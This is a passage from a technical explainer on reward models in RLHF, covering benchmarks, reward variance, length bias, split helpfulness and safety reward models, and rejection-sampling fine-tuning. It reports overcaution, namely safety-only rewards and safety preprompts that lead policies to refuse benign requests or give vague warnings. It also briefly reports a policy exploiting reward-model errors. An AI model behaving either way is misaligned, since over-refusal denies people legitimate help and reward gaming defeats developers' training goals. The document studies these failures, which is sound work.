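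Public benchmarks extend this to many kinds of task. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six domains (factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also exceed the differences among the right ones, because otherwise training would push the policy to favor one right answer over another, such as "red" over "green", for no reason.

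Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it selects replies. They generated 16 replies to each prompt from several other benchmarks, selected the reply that each of 113 reward models scored highest, and measured the quality of the selected replies. The correlation between this quality and the RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87.

The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B from its SFT checkpoint, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models produced worse policies. But among suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, the trained policies were about equally good, scoring close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached on the same preference data.

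Some reward models with top scores barely improved the policy. These had started from a different model line, such as Llama Instruct, while the policy came from Tülu SFT. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own checkpoint instead of downloading the finished model. This agrees with Meta's decision to start from its own chat checkpoints. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top models on the first RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after RLHF.

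### Why the spread of scores matters

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are, because it raises the probability of replies that score above the policy's average and lowers the rest. If all the likely replies have nearly the same score, the scores provide little training signal.

Suppose a policy gives replies A and B with a probability of almost 0.5 each, and C almost never. One reward model scores A, B and C as 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them as 1, 0.9 and −1. Both models put the replies in the same order and have the same range of scores, but over the replies the policy usually gives, the variance is 0.25 for the first model and 0.0025 for the second. Rescaling the scores to a standard range would not remove this difference, because most of the second model's range lies between B and C, and the policy hardly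 ever gives C.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low reward variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. This happens because the gradient and its higher derivatives both shrink with the variance, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly.

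To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as a stand-in for true human preference. They trained several new reward models on its labels, varying the proportion of replies that came from the policy (Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model) rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked every pair of replies correctly but gave them nearly equal scores.

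| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and a negative correlation with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to demonstrate the effect, so the exact values are only a rough guide.

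More variance is not always better. In another experiment, a reward model with low accuracy had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised its own score the most, but the true reward did not rise with it. Over longer training, true reward under an imperfect model also levelled off sooner and could fall, as the policy exploited the model's errors. A perfectly accurate model is always the best choice for picking the best of several replies, because only their order matters. This fits the strong correlation Malik and colleagues found for best-of-n and the weak one for PPO.

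The results also support Meta's practice of collecting new comparisons from each new chat model. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback performed best on UltraFeedback and worst on the policy's own replies, and models of this kind worked poorly for training policies. A developer can check for this before any reinforcement learning by sampling several replies per prompt from the current policy, having people label a few hundred pairs, and measuring the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores within each prompt. The most direct test, though, is a short training run with two or three candidate reward models.

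### Length and style bias

A preference label doesn't record why the annotator chose a reply, so the reward model has to infer the reasons from patterns across many pairs, and some of those patterns are misleading. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer replies are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets. A reward model trained on such data can learn to score longer replies higher even when they are no better.

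A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a reward model is biased toward length, because a longer reply may contain more useful content. A test for this bias has to hold quality fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took an incorrect answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171 words, then had a model pad the correct one to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding.

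All five reward models failed the test. An older one, based on a small model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was the shorter one, often picking the padded answer instead. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

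Fein and colleagues measured a bias against answers that express doubt by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When the correct answer began this way, reward-model accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy against such a reward model would teach the policy to sound certain.

A developer can test a reward model for style bias by counting surface features and checking whether they change the score when the content stays the same. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A harder test uses pairs of replies in which style and quality conflict, so a model that relies on formatting will do badly. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a part of the RM-Bench benchmark in which the better reply always has the plainer style, and a set of real user votes in which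 people preferred the shorter or less formatted reply.

Developers have tried several remedies for length bias. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists datasets balanced by length, explicit length penalties, and ODIN, a method that trains separate outputs for quality and length and discards the length output before training the policy. Fein and colleagues corrected reward models after training. They found the difference between the average hidden states for padded and concise correct answers, and removed that direction from the hidden state before it reached the scalar head. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without making the models less accurate on the concise ones. The same method worked for expressed doubt but not well for sycophancy, which seems to have no single direction to remove.

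Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that length, confidence and agreement with the user often occur together in preferred replies, so a policy that is no longer rewarded for length may learn to sound confident or agree with the user instead. After a correction for length, the tests for the other biases need to be repeated on both the old test pairs and the policy's new replies.

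## Building separate helpfulness and safety reward models

Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately because the two goals can conflict. It trained a reward model for each goal, then wrote a rule for choosing between their scores during reinforcement learning.

### The case for two models

Touvron and colleagues argue that conflicting goals can confuse a reward model during training. Besides ranking replies, a single model would have to recognise from the prompt whether a request is adversarial, because that determines which kind of reply should rank higher. The conflict appears in their plots of both models' scores on the safety test set, where some safe replies scored high on safety and low on helpfulness, and some unsafe ones did the reverse.

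Each model was better than the other on its own kind of comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Meta helpfulness, "significantly better" only | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Meta safety, all pairs | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Meta safety, "significantly better" only | 89.9 | 94.3 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 72.0 | 55.4 |
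| Anthropic harmlessness | 71.0 | 74.7 |

The safety model is poor at ranking responses by helpfulness. It is 7 percentage points less accurate than the helpfulness model on Meta's helpfulness pairs, and only 1.7 points more accurate on Meta's safety pairs. If the safety test set had 2,000 pairs, each model's accuracy on it would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 1.7-point gap is small but probably real, since the safety model is more accurate at all four grades of preference.

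Much of this asymmetry comes from the training data. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all its helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data, sampled from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. It trained the safety model on a mix of 90% safety data, from Meta's safety set and Anthropic's harmlessness set, and 10% helpfulness data. So the helpfulness model was also trained on many safety comparisons, which made it close to a general-purpose reward model.

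Helpfulness data, which made up 10% of the safety model's training mix, mainly improved its accuracy on pairs in which both replies were safe, which made up nearly half of the safety set. Two safe replies often don't differ much in safety, so annotators probably chose between them based on how useful each one was.

These accuracies show that the two models specialised, but not that one model trained on a balanced mix would have done worse. Touvron and colleagues report no such comparison. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) come closer to one in *Safe RLHF*, where crowdworkers ranked the same replies either separately for helpfulness and harmlessness or once for overall quality. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness labels and 66.5% of safety labels, but on only 61.7% of overall labels. A policy trained with PPO on the overall labels became more helpful, but its harmlessness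 improved much less than with separate labels and models. The two runs also used different training objectives, so separation may not account for the whole difference. The agreement figures don't depend on the training objective, and they support Meta's decision to separate the goals at the annotation stage.

Helpfulness and safety conflict on fewer requests than the use of separate reward models might suggest. Meta trained six variants of Llama 2-Chat, each with about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. However, the variants with more safety data also refused more legitimate requests, a problem that an average score can hide.

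### Teaching the safety model an absolute boundary

A model trained with the pairwise loss can learn that one reply is safer than another without learning whether either is safe. Meta needed its safety model to learn both, so it added an auxiliary loss, computed from the annotators' safe and unsafe labels, to the model's ranking loss.

Meta passes its reward scores through a logistic function, which maps them to between 0 and 1 and turns a raw score of zero into 0.5. When replies scoring below 0.5 were counted as unsafe, the model caught 73.0% of unsafe replies without the auxiliary loss and 90.4% with it. Ranking accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. All three groups of pairs improved slightly, and the gain was largest, from 93.0% to 94.3%, for pairs with a safe chosen reply and an unsafe rejected one.

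The rise in recall needs careful interpretation, because a model that scored every reply below 0.5 would also catch all the unsafe ones, and Touvron and colleagues don't say how many safe replies fell below 0.5. The ranking loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so 0.5 was a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for the model without the auxiliary loss. Part of the gain may therefore come from moving the boundary to the right place. That was still useful, because Meta's next step depends on a threshold.

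Touvron and colleagues give no formula for the auxiliary loss. Dai and colleagues published one for a model built on the same idea. Their *cost model* gives harmful replies positive scores and harmless replies negative ones. For a pair in which reply $a$ is more harmful than reply $b$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln\sigma(C_a - C_b) - \ln\sigma(s_a C_a) - \ln\sigma(s_b C_b),$$

where $C$ is the cost and $s$ is +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term ranks the replies. The other two push each cost to the correct side of zero.

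Suppose annotators labelled both replies harmful, and the model gives them costs of 0.5 and −0.5. The order is right, so the ranking term is only 0.313. But the second reply's negative cost wrongly classifies it as safe, so its label term is 0.974. Adding 1 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged and lowers the total loss from 1.761 to 0.989. Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary reply whose cost is zero, which keeps the whole loss within the Bradley–Terry model.

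They also tried using an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost. The resulting policy improved much less in harmlessness than one trained with the combined cost model, plausibly because a classifier is not trained to rank harmful replies by severity. Its output is therefore less useful for moving a policy from very harmful replies to mildly harmful ones.

### Combining the two scores

For PPO, Meta had to reduce the two scores to one reward. It tagged the prompts in its dataset that might provoke an unsafe reply. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, the rule is

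$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The chosen score then goes through the logit function, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, which reverses the logistic function and recovers the raw score. Near the ends of the scale, the logistic function squeezes large differences into small ones. Scores of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by only 0.04, but their logits are 2.94 and 4.60.

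Finally, Meta whitened the results, which usually means subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation so that rewards have a predictable size. Touvron and colleagues found whitening important for stability and for keeping the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

Suppose an untagged prompt has two replies. Reply A is safe and fairly useful, while reply B is very useful but contains dangerous instructions. The logits in the batch have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

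| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Score the rule selects | 0.70 (helpfulness) | 0.10 (safety) |
| Logit | 0.85 | −2.20 |
| After whitening | 0.23 | −1.80 |

On helpfulness alone, B would have won with a logit of 2.94. The rule reverses the order.

If Meta had tagged the prompt, the rule would have used A's safety score too, giving a logit of 2.20. On tagged prompts, helpfulness counts only as far as the safety model has learned to reward it. A bare refusal with a safety score of 0.97 (logit 3.48) would therefore outscore a careful, informative answer with 0.93 (logit 2.59). Helpfulness data makes up 10% of the safety model's training data, which gives some protection against this.

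The rule is also discontinuous at the safety threshold. On an untagged prompt, a reply with a helpfulness score of 0.95 gets a logit of 2.94 if its safety score is 0.151, but −1.74 if it is 0.149. A tiny error in the safety score near the threshold can therefore turn a strong reward into a strong penalty.

The rule also doesn't always rank unsafe replies last. An unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.14 has a logit of −1.82, so it ranks above a harmless but useless reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05, whose logit is −2.94. The rule uses the two scales interchangeably, although Meta trained the models separately and nothing in the pairwise loss makes their scores comparable.

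### What the 0.15 threshold lets through

On Meta's safety test set, a threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. That is, 89% of the replies scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, and 55% of all unsafe replies scored below it. If one of the other 45% answers an untagged prompt, its reward comes only from the helpfulness model, which may give a detailed harmful answer a high score.

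The labels in Meta's safety data imply that about 44% of the replies were unsafe. If the test set had the same proportion, 440 of every 1,000 replies would be unsafe. The threshold would catch 242 of these and wrongly flag about 30 of the 560 safe replies.

Meta could have caught more unsafe replies by raising the threshold. At 0.5, as the auxiliary-loss test showed, the safety model catches about 90% of them. But the threshold matters only for untagged prompts, and most of these are presumably ordinary requests, which rarely get unsafe replies. If only 10 in 1,000 replies to untagged prompts are unsafe, and the model makes errors at the same rates as on the test set, the 0.15 threshold would catch five or six unsafe replies and wrongly flag about 53 safe ones. The real number of false flags is probably much lower, because safe replies to everyday questions are easier to recognise than safe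 replies to adversarial ones. Still, with a higher threshold, the safety model would have scored more ordinary answers, and it measures helpfulness poorly.

This design therefore relies mainly on the tags and uses the threshold to catch the worst replies to prompts that Meta's tagging missed. How well the design worked overall depends on how many risky prompts went untagged, which Touvron and colleagues don't report.

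### Safety context distillation

Meta also used the safety model to choose training examples. Llama 2-Chat gave safer answers when the prompt began with a reminder such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". Context distillation trains a model to answer that way without the reminder:

1. Meta put a safety reminder, called a preprompt, before an adversarial prompt and had the model answer.
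2. The safety model scored this answer and the model's original answer to the same prompt.
3. If the new answer scored higher, Meta kept it as a training example, with the preprompt removed. Otherwise it discarded the new answer.
4. Meta fine-tuned the model on the examples it had kept.

Meta generated the preprompts from templates, using adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". It also tailored some preprompts to the risk category that annotators had assigned to each prompt. For misinformation, for example, Meta instructed the model to refute the false claim, give evidence and suggest further sources. The tailored preprompts raised safety scores more than generic ones.

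The check in step 3 is there because the method can make good answers worse. When the original answer was good, the preprompt tended to make the model too cautious, and it replied with vague, general concerns. The largest gains came on prompts where the original answer had scored very low. Meta also limited the method to adversarial prompts, because on ordinary ones it reduced quality and led to more false refusals.

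This produces better first answers to difficult prompts without anyone having to write them. But the safety model is the only check, so if it gives high scores to vague warnings, those warnings become training examples.

### A safety penalty that adjusts during training

Dai and colleagues replaced a fixed combination rule with a constraint. Their method maximises the average helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost below a limit:

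$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0.$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, training subtracts $\lambda C$ from the reward, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. When the policy breaks the limit, $\lambda$ rises, which increases the penalty for harmful replies. It falls when the policy is comfortably within the limit, so helpfulness counts for more.

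*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives an explicit update:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C.$$

Here $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, estimated from a moving average, and $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and an excess of 0.5, the new $\lambda$ is 1.05. If the average cost is 0.5 below the limit, $\lambda$ drops to 0.95. The method also divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large penalty weight doesn't enlarge the updates.

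Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, and ran three rounds of training, collecting new comparisons each time. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies. On the evaluation prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges rated the final model well above Alpaca for helpfulness. However, Alpaca was an easy model to improve, and the prompts found through the attacks account for some of the gain in safety.

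The more informative test compared the adjustable penalty with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the adjustable penalty still beat them in GPT-4's evaluations. This experiment doesn't show how Llama 2's method would have compared. Dai and colleagues place it among the methods that need such weights set by hand, but Meta's rule switches between two scores and never adds them.

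With the adjustable penalty, the developer sets a limit instead of searching for the weight that achieves it, which is harder to choose. However, the constraint applies only to the average cost. Nine replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 8 average −1, which can satisfy the limit even though one reply in ten is very harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that address this. HC-RLHF requires the constraint to hold with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised training instead of reinforcement learning.

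### Choosing the judge by prompt

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a simpler arrangement. DeepSeek also trained two reward models, but each prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the corresponding model scores the reply, with no threshold or combined score. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used 66,000 helpfulness prompts and 12,000 safety prompts.

The two models also score different parts of the reply. R1 writes out its reasoning before its final answer. The helpfulness model, trained on pairs of replies, scores only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model also scores the reasoning, which can contain harmful content even when the final answer is a polite refusal. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with replies individually labelled safe or unsafe.

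Labelling single replies trains the safety model on an absolute boundary directly, so DeepSeek didn't need an auxiliary loss to add one. These labels are also simpler to collect than comparisons. The drawback is that the method depends entirely on how DeepSeek sorted the prompts. If a prompt in the helpfulness set draws a dangerous reply, the safety model never scores it, whereas Meta's threshold would catch some of these replies. On a safety prompt, the reward doesn't favour a useful safe answer over a refusal.

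InternLM2, a Chinese open-weight model, uses a single reward model for different kinds of preference. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) presents this *conditional reward model* as an alternative to Llama 2's separate models. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, sets the standard the reward model applies. During PPO, the developers add the appropriate prompt before the reward model scores each reply, but they don't include it in the policy's input. This works because the reward model starts from an SFT model already trained to follow instructions.

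The main advantage of a single reward model is that it needs fewer computing resources. InternLM2's PPO training already used four models of equal size, and a second reward model would have made five. A single model can also learn from all the data, which for InternLM2 was up to 2.4 million preference pairs covering dialogue, poetry, coding, mathematics and other tasks. But someone still has to choose the right instruction for each prompt, so a prompt sorted into the wrong category is judged by the wrong standard, as in DeepSeek's design.

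InternLM2 also uses a different loss from Meta, which used a margin to push the scores of pairs with a clear winner further apart. InternLM2's loss instead gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. If the model gives the right reply a 90% chance of winning, the loss on that pair shrinks to 4% of its usual value. A second term keeps scores between −5 and 5, so the developers don't have to retune PPO for each new reward model. This term doesn't make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe replies.

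### Safety classifiers as rewards

Developers can now use a ready-made safety classifier as the reward. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests this on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The first version of the reward gave a reply 1 if both its reasoning and final answer were safe, and 0 otherwise.

The second version added a helpfulness model, WorldPM, whose score we can call $H$:

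$$R = \begin{cases} \min(-10, H) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, H) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ H & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An unsafe reply can score at most −10, and a refusal at most −5. A safe, useful answer therefore scores higher than a refusal, which normally scores higher than an unsafe answer. Unlike Meta's rule on tagged prompts, this rule rewards the policy for finding a safe answer that still helps.

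The table gives results in percent for Qwen3-4B answering without written reasoning. Two other models judged safety, and Arena-Hard measures the quality of general answers.

| Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusals | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

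With the safety-only reward, the policy learned to refuse almost everything. Of the test prompts, 2,000 were harmful and only 210 were benign, so caution was usually warranted. But if the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the policy must have refused at least 135 of the benign ones.

The combined reward largely solved this, but it has drawbacks. The two judges' safety scores for the resulting model differ by almost 12 points, which suggests that many of its replies are borderline. The reward also discourages refusing harmful requests, even though a plain refusal may be the best answer. With written reasoning switched on, the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

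A yes-or-no safety reward can also leave a policy with nothing to learn from. Many recent recipes train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to a prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. If every reply is unsafe, all the rewards are equal and the comparison is empty. For $G$ replies, each with probability $p$ of being safe, the chance of getting both safe and unsafe ones is

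$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If each reply has a 5% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one of eight is safe is 34%, and it falls to 8% if each has a 1% chance. The prompts that most need training are therefore the least likely to produce a safe reply. For Qwen3-4B, Alibaba dropped every prompt whose eight sampled replies were all safe or all unsafe, which saves computation but leaves out the hardest prompts.

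In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine GRPO with training the model to reproduce a written safe answer to each harmful prompt. They also use different rewards for harmful and benign prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, plain GRPO reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful replies from 38.2% to 32.6%, while their full method reduced it to 3.2%.

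When all the replies are unsafe, a graded safety score such as Meta's would still separate a very harmful reply from a mildly harmful one, because Meta's annotators also ranked pairs of unsafe replies. But as Chen and colleagues point out, GRPO would then reinforce the least harmful reply in the group, which is still unsafe. A written answer shows the model what it should have said.

### Rubrics

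A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model uses to judge a reply. For a question about medication, the criteria might be that the reply gives the correct dose, warns of interactions and avoids needless refusal. Developers can read and edit these criteria, which they can't do with the weights of a scalar reward model.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that its rubric-based judge averages 89.4 on four reward-model benchmarks, against 84.3 for the best open scalar reward model. These benchmarks cover preferences in general and don't focus on safety. The judge also has to work through the criteria for each comparison, and the developers list cost as an unsolved problem.

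*RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the safety of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Its judge scores several aspects of behaviour, and a weighted sum combines the scores into one reward. The researchers also tested letting the judge set the weights for each task. Across three models, including the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash, fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than the judge's weights and about the same usefulness, so the researchers kept the fixed weights.

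Splitting a reward into criteria doesn't remove the conflict between them, since a policy that refuses every request still satisfies the safety criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends separate safety and helpfulness objectives, as in Safe RLHF, or a reward model that balances several qualities at once. It also warns that a policy can learn to satisfy the rubric it trains on but do less well under a different judge's rubric.

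## Fine-tuning by rejection sampling

Once a developer has a reward model, the simplest way to improve a policy is to sample several replies to each prompt and fine-tune the policy on the ones that score highest. Researchers call this rejection sampling, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) or reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT). It needs no reinforcement learning algorithm, because the last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Meta used it alone for the early RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat and added PPO later.

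### The procedure

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training, with no standard implementation. Most versions follow the same steps:

1. The developer chooses a set of prompts. Reusing the SFT prompts is easiest, but it can cause some overfitting.
2. The current policy generates $n$ replies to each prompt. (Touvron and colleagues call this number $K$.)
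3. The reward model scores every reply, and the developer keeps the best ones.
4. The developer fine-tunes the policy on the kept replies, with the same loss as in SFT.
5. The new policy generates the next set of replies, and the cycle repeats.

A chat service can also stop after step 3 and show the user the highest-scoring reply, which is called best-of-$n$ sampling. This leaves the model unchanged, and the service has to generate $n$ replies to every request. Fine-tuning generates the extra replies during training instead, so that the model gives a better reply at the first attempt.

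The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it has a more exact meaning. A statistician who can't sample directly from a distribution $p$ draws from a simpler distribution $q$ instead, and accepts each draw $y$ with probability $p(y)/(Mq(y))$, where $M$ is a constant large enough to keep this ratio from exceeding 1. The accepted draws follow $p$ exactly. Best-of-n has no such target distribution, and it always keeps one reply out of $n$, even if all are bad.

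Developers also have to decide what "best" means across prompts. Lambert compares two rules on an example with five prompts and four replies to each.

| Prompt | Scores | Best reply per prompt | Best five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

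Taking the best five replies overall gives a higher average score but drops prompt 5 entirely. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that this rule can bias the data toward easy prompts. It also compares scores across prompts, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee that such comparisons are meaningful. Taking the best reply to each prompt, as Meta did, avoids both problems.

### How much the best reply gains

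Suppose the scores of a policy's replies to a prompt follow a normal distribution. The table gives the expected score of the best of $n$ replies, in standard deviations above the mean. It also gives the chance that the best reply outscores one new reply from the same policy, and the usual figure for the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the policy.

| $n$ | Expected best score | Chance of beating a fresh reply | KL divergence (nats) |
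|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 3.62 |

Going from 4 replies to 16 raises the expected best score by 0.74 standard deviations. Raising it by another 0.74 takes 84 more replies. Returns diminish because a new reply helps only if it beats all the earlier ones. The 17th reply has a 1 in 17 chance of doing so, and the 101st has a 1 in 101 chance. For large $n$, the expected best score grows only about as fast as the square root of $\ln n$.

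The same reasoning gives the third column. Among $n+1$ replies from one policy, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first $n$ beats the remaining one with probability $n/(n+1)$. This holds for any distribution of scores without ties. Ties lower the probability, so $n/(n+1)$ is an upper limit in general.

Reaching a given quality takes fewer replies over several rounds than in a single round. If fine-tuning reproduced the best-of-4 distribution perfectly, the best of 4 replies from the new model would be as good as the best of 16 from the old one, so two rounds would need 8 replies per prompt instead of 16. Two rounds of 10 would match one round of 100. Real fine-tuning falls short of this, but the calculation helps explain why developers prefer several rounds.

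### The KL formula and its limits

The last column of the table comes from a formula that many papers use:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To derive it, replace each reply's score by its percentile $u$, the share of the policy's replies that score lower. For a single random reply, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, high values are more likely, with density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence between the two is

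$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-16 sampling moves the distribution of replies equally far from the original policy whether the reward model is excellent or useless.

The derivation assumes that no two of the $n$ replies are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely replies, one better than the other. Best-of-n gives the worse reply only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^n$. With $n = 4$, the true divergence is 0.46 nats, against 0.64 from the formula. With $n = 100$, it is 0.69 against 3.62. The true divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, which is the divergence of a policy that always gives the better reply.

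The formula is nearly exact for long replies. If no reply has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is less than 0.0005 nats when $n = 16$ and $\delta$ is one in a million. The formula fails on prompts with one obvious answer. Beirami and colleagues found it already loose at about 20 samples for "What is the capital of France?". The errors are always overestimates, so published results that rely on the formula make best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

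Best-of-n raises the reward nearly as much as any method can for a given KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, best-of-n behaves asymptotically like the optimal policy for KL-constrained reinforcement learning.

These results describe best-of-n sampling and apply only approximately to a model fine-tuned on the selected replies. According to *PosteriorBench* (2026), fine-tuning on filtered samples minimises an estimate of the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would reproduce the filtered distribution. In practice, the model is trained on perhaps one winning reply per prompt, often for several epochs, and has to generalise to new prompts. Developers should therefore use sampled replies to measure how far the fine-tuned model has moved.

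### Temperature and the number of samples

For Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues drew replies from the newest model and scored them with the best reward model they had at the time. They plotted the highest and median scores against the number of replies per prompt, up to 100. The highest score kept rising with more replies while the median stayed flat, and they interpreted the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best reply. They don't report how many replies they drew per prompt in training.

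The gap also depends on temperature. A higher temperature makes replies more varied, which raises the chance of an exceptional one but lowers the average quality. If it lowers the mean score from 0 to −0.3 and raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.25, the expected best score among 4 replies falls slightly, from 1.03 to 0.99. The expected best of 16 rises from 1.77 to 1.91, and the expected best of 100 from 2.51 to 2.84. The best temperature therefore tends to rise as a developer draws more replies.

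For an RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 replies. This is high, since a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range, with 10 to 30 or more replies per prompt. Touvron and colleagues found that RLHF shifts the best temperature, probably because it concentrates probability on fewer replies, so a higher setting is needed to restore variety. They therefore recommend adjusting the temperature again for each new version. At 1.3, the KL formula measures the distance from the policy as sampled at 1.3, but users normally get replies sampled at a lower temperature.

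### Training small models on a large model's replies

Meta ran rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, then fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected replies. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

One reason to generate replies with a stronger model is that more of them are worth keeping. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about the weather with tools, 55.0% of the 27-billion-parameter model's attempts earned full credit before fine-tuning, compared with 31.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Generating one set of replies for the whole model family also avoids repeating the search at each size.

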